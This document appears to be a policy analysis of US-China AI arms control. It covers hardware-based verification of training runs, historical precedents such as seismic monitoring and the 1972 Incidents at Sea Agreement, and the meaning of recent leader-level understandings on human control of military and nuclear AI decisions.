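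Nuclear inspectors are still working on the same problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a measurement that would compare a warhead with a trusted example by counting neutrons only at selected energies, so inspectors would never see the full spectrum. The method also doesn't use the digital electronics of earlier versions, so neither side would have to worry that someone had tampered with them.

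The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that checking compliance with rules on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It described a scheme that combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they could check sensitive records without seeing them. It was much less hopeful about checking AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where it expected severe political obstacles.

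*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a detailed design for the first part. It proposes putting a device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device calculates hashes of the traffic, the same kind of short fingerprint that Gubrud and Altmann wanted for records of drone attacks. The monitors receive only the hashes. Later they can pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to the verified data centre, which checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared work would have produced those data.

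Each side would worry that the other could use the device to cheat. The operator might hide messages in the timing of its data or in unused parts of the packets, so the device evens out the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. The monitors might use the device to steal data. To rule this out, a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to them. The two sides never have to trust the same chip. This is valuable because, according to a review cited by Cankaya and colleagues, no single method can prove that a capable state has not tampered with a chip.

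Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The design is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out, not to prevent the run itself. If 1,000 bytes a second still leaked through, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up about two terabytes, would take 63 years. But the operator could leave the model where it was and smuggle out only its answers. A page of text would get through every three seconds, which is fast enough for a military plan. The monitors would therefore also need to check what the chips were doing, and Cankaya and colleagues are working on further taps inside the cluster.

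Daley mentions other recent work that measured and reduced how much information leaks in six limited verification tasks. He considers the method useful but says the work does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a determined state. Safeguards of this kind also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

### Twenty years of joint tests

Daley also wants American and Chinese specialists to start testing monitoring methods before their governments take fixed positions on a treaty. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on seismic monitoring in Geneva. In a United Nations meeting record (1976), Sweden's delegate proposes a group to study how countries could cooperate in monitoring a complete nuclear test ban, although no such ban was close at the time.

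The group spent two decades designing and testing a worldwide network. In its large experiments, countries exchanged seismic recordings and analysed them together. A United Nations report on the second experiment lists contributions from experts in 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. When governments negotiated a complete ban in the 1990s, they could adopt much of a system that scientists had already tested. The 1996 treaty provides for 50 main seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones.

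The example supports Daley's claim that technical work can come before political agreement. It is weaker evidence that such work produces agreement, since the Cold War ended in the meantime. The US Senate also rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. The experts also had an easier subject, because earthquakes behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976, while AI training methods change within months. Daley accepts that nobody can wait 20 years and proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first, involving chip makers and laboratories.

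He would also have specialists try to defeat the monitoring under conditions the parties had agreed in advance, with independent repetition and published margins of error. In 1959 such a procedure might have shown the difference between a cavity that worked in theory and one that someone could dig, though senators would still be free to reject the result.

### Objections to counting and capping

Michaela Dodge, a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and the physicist Michael Hochberg reject the whole idea. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign, and inspectors could not tell these uses apart from an inventory. Dodge and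 Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making machines and access to cloud computing instead.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot count what a finished model does, but Daley's rule counts the computation used to train it, whatever its later use, and sets no cap. They also say that computing time cannot be inspected, yet their policy requires governments to know where the chips are and who is using them. They cite smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers renting restricted chips over the internet as proof that current controls have gaps. Those gaps would weaken Daley's agreement too, but it would at least oblige China to account for the chips it holds.

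Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect US courts to make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese government would let its companies ignore it. They add that finding a violation achieves little if nobody acts, as when other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but did not stop it. Daley agrees that a rule needs agreed consequences and suggests extra inspections or a loss of market access. Monitoring equipment cannot show whether either government would impose these on the other.

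Other researchers think a modest version is feasible. In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they check compliance. The 1991 START treaty scored highest, with 59, and the INF Treaty scored 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although it covers some of the most dangerous weapons. The researchers conclude that AI companies could report on their largest models, with further checks when something triggers them, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to arrange. This conclusion is largely a judgement, because the scores depend on the researchers' chosen weights and none of the agreements is about AI. A similar proposal in the same series, published by Uppsala University (2026), would start with continuous monitoring and send inspectors only when it shows an anomaly.

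Reporting of this kind would work best with a high threshold, because each country could then check the other's reports mainly by satellite, but it would get weaker over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need only about 1.1 × 10^25, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in about a month instead of 290 days. To keep covering the same models, the countries would have to lower the threshold to a ninth of its original level and look for smaller clusters that satellites often miss. Companies can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which no limit on training would cover. Daley therefore expects the countries to keep revising what they monitor.

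## US-Chinese understandings on human control and AI incidents

Since November 2024, the United States and China have reached loose understandings about human control of nuclear weapons and about warning each other of AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary says there is a third, on military decisions in general. The two countries have agreed on nothing as demanding as Daley's plan for monitoring training runs. None of the understandings limits a weapon, so they are at most confidence-building measures.

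### From Lima to Shenzhen

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

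Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, answered questions about the statement in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere", though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. A reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to sign a similar text at a summit in Seoul and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at the leaders' previous meeting and now there was one. He classed the statement as risk reduction rather than arms control, which he took to be about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

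In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The two sides reached further understandings when Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences. The two governments establish an AI dialogue, schedule its next session for November and promise a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The document also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

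The American text is nearly identical but refers to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers because he dislikes the word "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither version defines an incident in its passages on the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A Beijing analyst quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) was more positive. He thought that contacts between officials and between the armed forces could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

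Shortly before Trump and Xi next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a dialogue there would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua's account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump used the occasion to reject global regulation of AI.

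The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has included the agreement in a written statement or explained how it will work. Bessent's account may well be accurate, but without a text, the two governments could have different understandings of what they agreed to.

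### Three versions of one promise

During the interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ more than they first appear to. The table applies each description to cases from earlier sections.

| Bessent's wording, shortened | Patriot battery in automatic mode | Drone that searches for its own targets | Strike on the Minab school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans take part in any military decision AI makes | Breaks it, if each launch is a decision | Breaks it, if each attack is a decision | Complies |
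| AI is not autonomous in major military actions | Depends on whether a launch is "major" | Depends on the size of the attack | Complies |
| No major operation begins without a human | Complies | Complies, if someone ordered the operation | Complies |

The first version would restrict weapons that the United States has used for decades. The third would restrict almost nothing, because a president or general already orders every major operation. An army could comply with it by having a human order the start of a war and leaving every later choice to software.

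The strike on the school complies with all three, because officers approved it. But they had relied on software to build and vet the target list, and some assumed it had checked the intelligence. A promise that humans will be "involved" does not cover what they know or how long they have to think.

### What human control of a nuclear decision would require

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but much can go wrong before a leader decides anything. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right; sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

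Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If a program had done his job and passed the alarm straight to the Soviet leaders, a human would still have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement would therefore allow a government to automate Petrov's post.

The United States has gone further on its own, promising in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to cover a post like Petrov's. China has published no equivalent, so the shared promise is narrower than the American one.

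How much control a person really has also depends on time. The next table gives a rough breakdown of the minutes available to a country that wants to fire its own missiles before an attack lands. The flight times are typical, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Confirming the warning | 5 | 5 |
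| Reaching the leader | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 16 | 1 |

Suppose that better software confirms the warning in two minutes instead of five. The leader then has 19 minutes in the first case and four in the second. AI could strengthen human control by giving the leader more time. It could also weaken that control, because fewer people would have checked the warning and the leader would have little to rely on besides the software's conclusion. Whether the extra time is worth the loss of human checks depends on how often the software is wrong, which is hard to estimate for an event that has never happened. Parnas described the same difficulty for missile defence.

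A country that plans to wait for an attack to land before retaliating has hours or days to decide. China traditionally planned this way, and it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch on warning. If China adopts that approach, its leaders will face the deadlines in the table, and the decision covered by the Lima agreement will be much more hurried than it was in 2024.

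A government could give the promise some content without helping an attacker much.

| Fact | What a state could probably disclose | What it would want to keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether any system can launch without a person | That it has no such system | Little, unless it relies on one to deter an attack |
| What software filters the warning data | Whether trained models take part, and whether two kinds of sensor have to agree | Detection thresholds and blind spots |
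| How long the leader has | Whether it plans to launch before an attack lands | How many minutes each step takes |
| Who can give or stop an order | The legal chain of authority | Where these people are and how orders reach them |
| What advice AI gives the leader | Whether a model may propose or rank options | War plans, prompts and documents |
| How crews prepare for false alarms | That exercises include them | How often crews fail |

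An attacker who knew the detection thresholds could try to stay below them, and one who knew the timings could plan a strike to arrive before anyone could respond. The information in the middle column is much less useful to an enemy. Some of it is already public for the United States, where the president can order a nuclear strike without any other official's agreement. That makes the US answer to "Who can stop an order" uncomfortable, for reasons unrelated to AI. Outsiders know far less about who would take part in a Chinese decision.

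Other governments could not verify most of these disclosures. A specific statement is still more useful than a general one, because a leaked document or a defector can contradict it. Hardly any evidence could show that a country had failed to maintain "human control", because the term has so many meanings.

Promising never to automate a nuclear launch may also give leaders more reason to fire on a doubtful warning. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, discusses "dead hand" systems, which would retaliate even if an attack had killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union's Perimeter reportedly worked partly in this way. Leaders who trust such a system can wait when a warning is doubtful, because retaliation will follow even if the attack is real. Horowitz and Scharre present the loss of this reassurance as a drawback of a ban, but also note that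 under a ban no malfunction could lead directly to a nuclear launch. Missile submarines that survive a first strike provide much of the same reassurance, so the argument for a dead hand is weakest for the countries with the best submarines.

Another option they discuss is to keep people on board any aircraft or other vehicle that carries nuclear weapons and is meant to return. Compliance would be easier to check than with a rule about warning software, since a bomber without a cockpit looks different. But a bomber with a cockpit could still fly with nobody in it.

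### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best-known model for an incident channel is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships had been following and harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Both governments wanted to prevent a captain's mistake from starting a war.

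The agreement requires ships to stay "well clear" of one another, without fixing a distance. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or to shine searchlights on a ship's bridge. Captains use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. Each side also gives three to five days' notice of activities at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the two navies exchange information through their attachés, and delegations meet every year to review what happened.

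Most of this requires little disclosure. A navy can promise not to aim its guns at the other side's ships without revealing how accurate the guns are. The other side can see whether a captain is complying, and each delegation can bring its own photographs and logs to the annual meeting.

Horowitz and Scharre write of the agreement's perceived success, but some of that success may be due to the broader improvement in US-Soviet relations in the 1970s. The agreement also did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, though the confrontation went no further. The governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

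The United States and China have tried similar measures. They signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued. China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, when tension was high after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them after the presidents met in November 2023.

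China may value such rules less than the Soviet Union did. Soviet and American ships shadowed each other in many seas, so both navies benefited from safer encounters. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces take place near China, and Chinese officials have long complained that rules for these encounters make it safer for American forces to keep coming.

### Rules for machines that meet at sea

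Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Other navies can observe an autonomous vessel's behaviour but not its code, so rules about behaviour avoid much of the difficulty that inspectors would have with a drone's software. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, which governed how ships treated one another in wartime in an era when captains could not ask their governments for orders. An autonomous vessel without a radio link is in a similar position.

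They would prefer rules that punish those who break them. If every country announced that its autonomous vessels would fire only if fired upon, each would have good reason not to shoot first. The agreement could also provide for advance notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents.

The shoot-second rule depends on a technical detail that Horowitz and Scharre do not discuss, which is how reliably a vessel can tell that someone has fired at it. Suppose that a vessel mistakes a flare, a water cannon or a sensor fault for an attack in 1 encounter out of 10,000. Two such vessels meet 1,000 times a year. The chance that at least one of them fires by mistake during the year is

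1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18%

The other vessel would then return fire, as its own rule allows. By the 3/n rule, a navy would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a mistake to show that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000, and its rivals would have to trust its report of the result. A rule that uncrewed vessels may not return fire at all in peacetime would be safer, and although a navy would lose some vessels under it, no sailors would be lost with them.

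Rules can also fail because obeying them makes a weapon useless. Prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship and ensure its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this in the First World War exposed itself to attack, and governments soon abandoned the rule. A ban on autonomous vessels coming within a mile of foreign warships might hold in peacetime, but a navy that relied on such vessels to track submarines would be tempted to ignore it.

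### An uncrewed vessel off Hainan

Suppose an American uncrewed patrol vessel loses its satellite link at two in the morning. It is 20 nautical miles off the Chinese island of Hainan and heading for the coast at 12 knots. It will enter China's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, in 40 minutes and reach the shore in 100.

The American duty officer has to decide what to say, and the Chinese officer who sees the vessel on radar has to decide how to answer.

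| | Useful and fairly safe to say | Useful but costly to say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The vessel has no crew; nobody ordered it in; its last course and speed; whether it is armed; what it does after losing contact | Why the link failed; what its sensors recorded; what its mission was |
| China | It can see the vessel; whether it intends to tow it away or sink it; when it will return it | Which radar found it; whether China jammed the link |

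If the vessel can fire, China most urgently needs to know whether it would treat a tow rope as an attack. The American officer can answer only if someone has told those on watch how the software behaves, and the crew of the Gettysburg did not know that their own identification system was faulty.

China also has to decide whether to believe the message, since a spy vessel's owner would claim an accident too. The timing of the message can help. Suppose that China initially thinks an accident and a spying mission equally likely. It expects the United States to send a warning before the vessel crosses the line in 80 percent of accidents but in only 10 percent of spying missions, because a warning tells the Chinese coastguard where to look. After an early warning, the chance of an accident is

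0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

If the message comes only after China has found the vessel, it is much weaker evidence of an accident. An American government would then claim an accident in nearly every case, say after 95 percent of real accidents and 90 percent of spying missions. The same calculation gives a 51 percent chance that it was an accident, so the message hardly changes China's estimate.

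The channel is therefore most valuable in the first 40 minutes. If the watch needs 15 minutes to confirm that the vessel is not responding and another 30 to get permission to tell China, the message goes out after 45 minutes, when the vessel is already in Chinese waters. To avoid this delay, the two navies could agree on a short standard message in advance and let duty officers send it without asking permission.

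Two cases show what happens without agreed procedures for handling incidents. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later, after the two governments had argued in public. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China called it a weather balloon blown off course, American officials called it a spy balloon, and a US fighter shot it down. The two countries had a hotline but no agreement on when either side had to answer it, and China declined the call when the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after the shootdown.

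The AI channel announced in September would also have to deal with less visible events. If an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, its victims may need days to find out where it came from. The agent may also belong to a private company whose government knows nothing about it. An agreement would have to specify which incidents it covers, how soon each side must reply, and which companies must report to their governments. The two countries could settle these terms without anyone disclosing how a model works.

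### Measures that ask for more detail

A notification can require almost as little of a country as a hotline message. Before an exercise, a navy could announce the area, the dates and the number of uncrewed vessels, and other countries could check much of this by observing the exercise.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous vehicles with lights, flags or radio signals. A mark would help a captain decide how to treat a vessel that does not answer the radio. But the mark could be false, and many systems change modes. The Patriot case shows that even the people operating a system can misunderstand what it will do next, so a foreign captain could easily misread a flashing light. Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. This requires no technical disclosure, but agreement is hardest in the areas where it would help most, because a country that withdraws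 its vessels from disputed waters may seem to be giving up its claim.

The Vienna Document is a more elaborate model. European and North American states, including Russia, last revised it in 2011. Its members exchange data on their forces every year and announce exercises 42 days ahead if at least 9,000 troops take part. They must invite observers if at least 13,000 take part, show each other new types of major weapons, and answer questions about unusual military activity within 48 hours. Miotto has proposed adapting the document to military AI.

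Some of its provisions would carry over well. A state could report how many armed drones with autonomous functions it holds, or invite foreign officers to watch a new type in action. The thresholds would be harder to adapt. They work because a tank's basic function stays the same, whereas an army could give 10,000 drones a new function overnight without moving any of them. Reporting every software update would produce more notices than anyone could read, and reporting only "major" ones would bring back the unsolved question of how large an update has to be before it matters.

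States can also stay just below a threshold. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise in 2017, 300 short of the number that would have required observers. Several NATO governments thought the true figure was far higher.

An exchange of test practices would be more detailed still. Horowitz and Scharre discuss, but do not recommend, having armed forces publish how they test AI systems without publishing the results. They compare this with the legal reviews that many states carry out before adopting a new weapon. The United States encourages other countries to conduct such reviews but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. In 2017 the Swedish institute SIPRI published a compendium describing how several states, mostly Western, organise their reviews. It shows that governments can explain who carries out a review, at what stage, and which legal questions they ask,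 without revealing anything about the weapon.

A description of test practices can still reveal weaknesses. If an army says that it tests its image recognisers in deserts and cities, an enemy may try operating in forests. Horowitz and Scharre themselves raise another objection, that a successful exchange would make the other side's weapons more reliable and therefore more dangerous in a war. Better testing by a rival is probably still worth having for systems that could start a war by accident, such as warning software or armed vessels on patrol. The United States has less obvious reason to help China improve a drone meant for use only after fighting has begun.

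### Declarations and who signed them

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Endorsing states agree that they should review the legality of weapons that use AI, train operators to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

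The first version, from February 2023, also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version, from November 2023, left this out. The broader wording has thus had less success than the narrower wording Xi accepted a year later.

The organisers of the summits on responsible military AI have tried to include China. China and the United States both endorsed the closing document of the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The text of the second, in Seoul in September 2024, mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, which uses AI-enabled weapons every day. Its principles include human responsibility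 for such weapons, clear chains of command, and testing.

Neither the United States nor China signed in A Coruña, but according to Bessent, their presidents agreed on something similar nine months later. Both governments may find a bilateral promise easier because nobody else has a say in what it means. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation, which fits this explanation.

### Reassurance without evidence

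Critics object that such measures reassure people without giving them any evidence. Horowitz and Scharre unintentionally support this objection when they point out that it would do little harm if another country broke a promise to keep nuclear launches under human control, because most states would sign only if their procedures already complied. But if states sign only when they already comply, the promise changes nothing, and a state that does not comply can sign too. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so Biden gave up nothing in Lima.

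General statements can also do harm, because a government can cite one as a reason not to negotiate anything stricter. That is a risk for the states that, as Puscas reported, do not want such measures to replace a treaty. The danger that a country will lower its guard seems smaller, since neither the United States nor China appears to have given up any weapon or research programme because of what the other said in Lima.

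These measures also do not stop a government that wants war. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours the document allows, and it invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure was meant to clear up misunderstandings and could not prevent the invasion, but Russia's silence was still informative. A vague promise would not provide that information, because it sets no deadline for a government to miss.

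The best reply to the critics is that these measures can produce knowledge that people negotiating later limits will need. Horowitz and Scharre describe dialogue as a building block for more substantive agreements. For example, seismologists spent two decades testing a monitoring network before the nuclear test ban, and navies that compared logs every year learned how the other side operated. If American and Chinese officers jointly reviewed incidents involving uncrewed vessels, they would learn which records survive, which terms they understand differently, and how quickly each side can explain what its machine was doing. The drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to know these things.

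The reply holds only for measures that produce such facts. An annual review of incidents produces them, and so does an exchange of test methods if specialists can question each other about the methods. The Lima statement and Bessent's account of Shenzhen have not yet produced any, although Sullivan was right that a principle can give officials permission to start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A written text that defined a "major" military action, or specified which incidents each side must report and how soon, would give their officials something to test.
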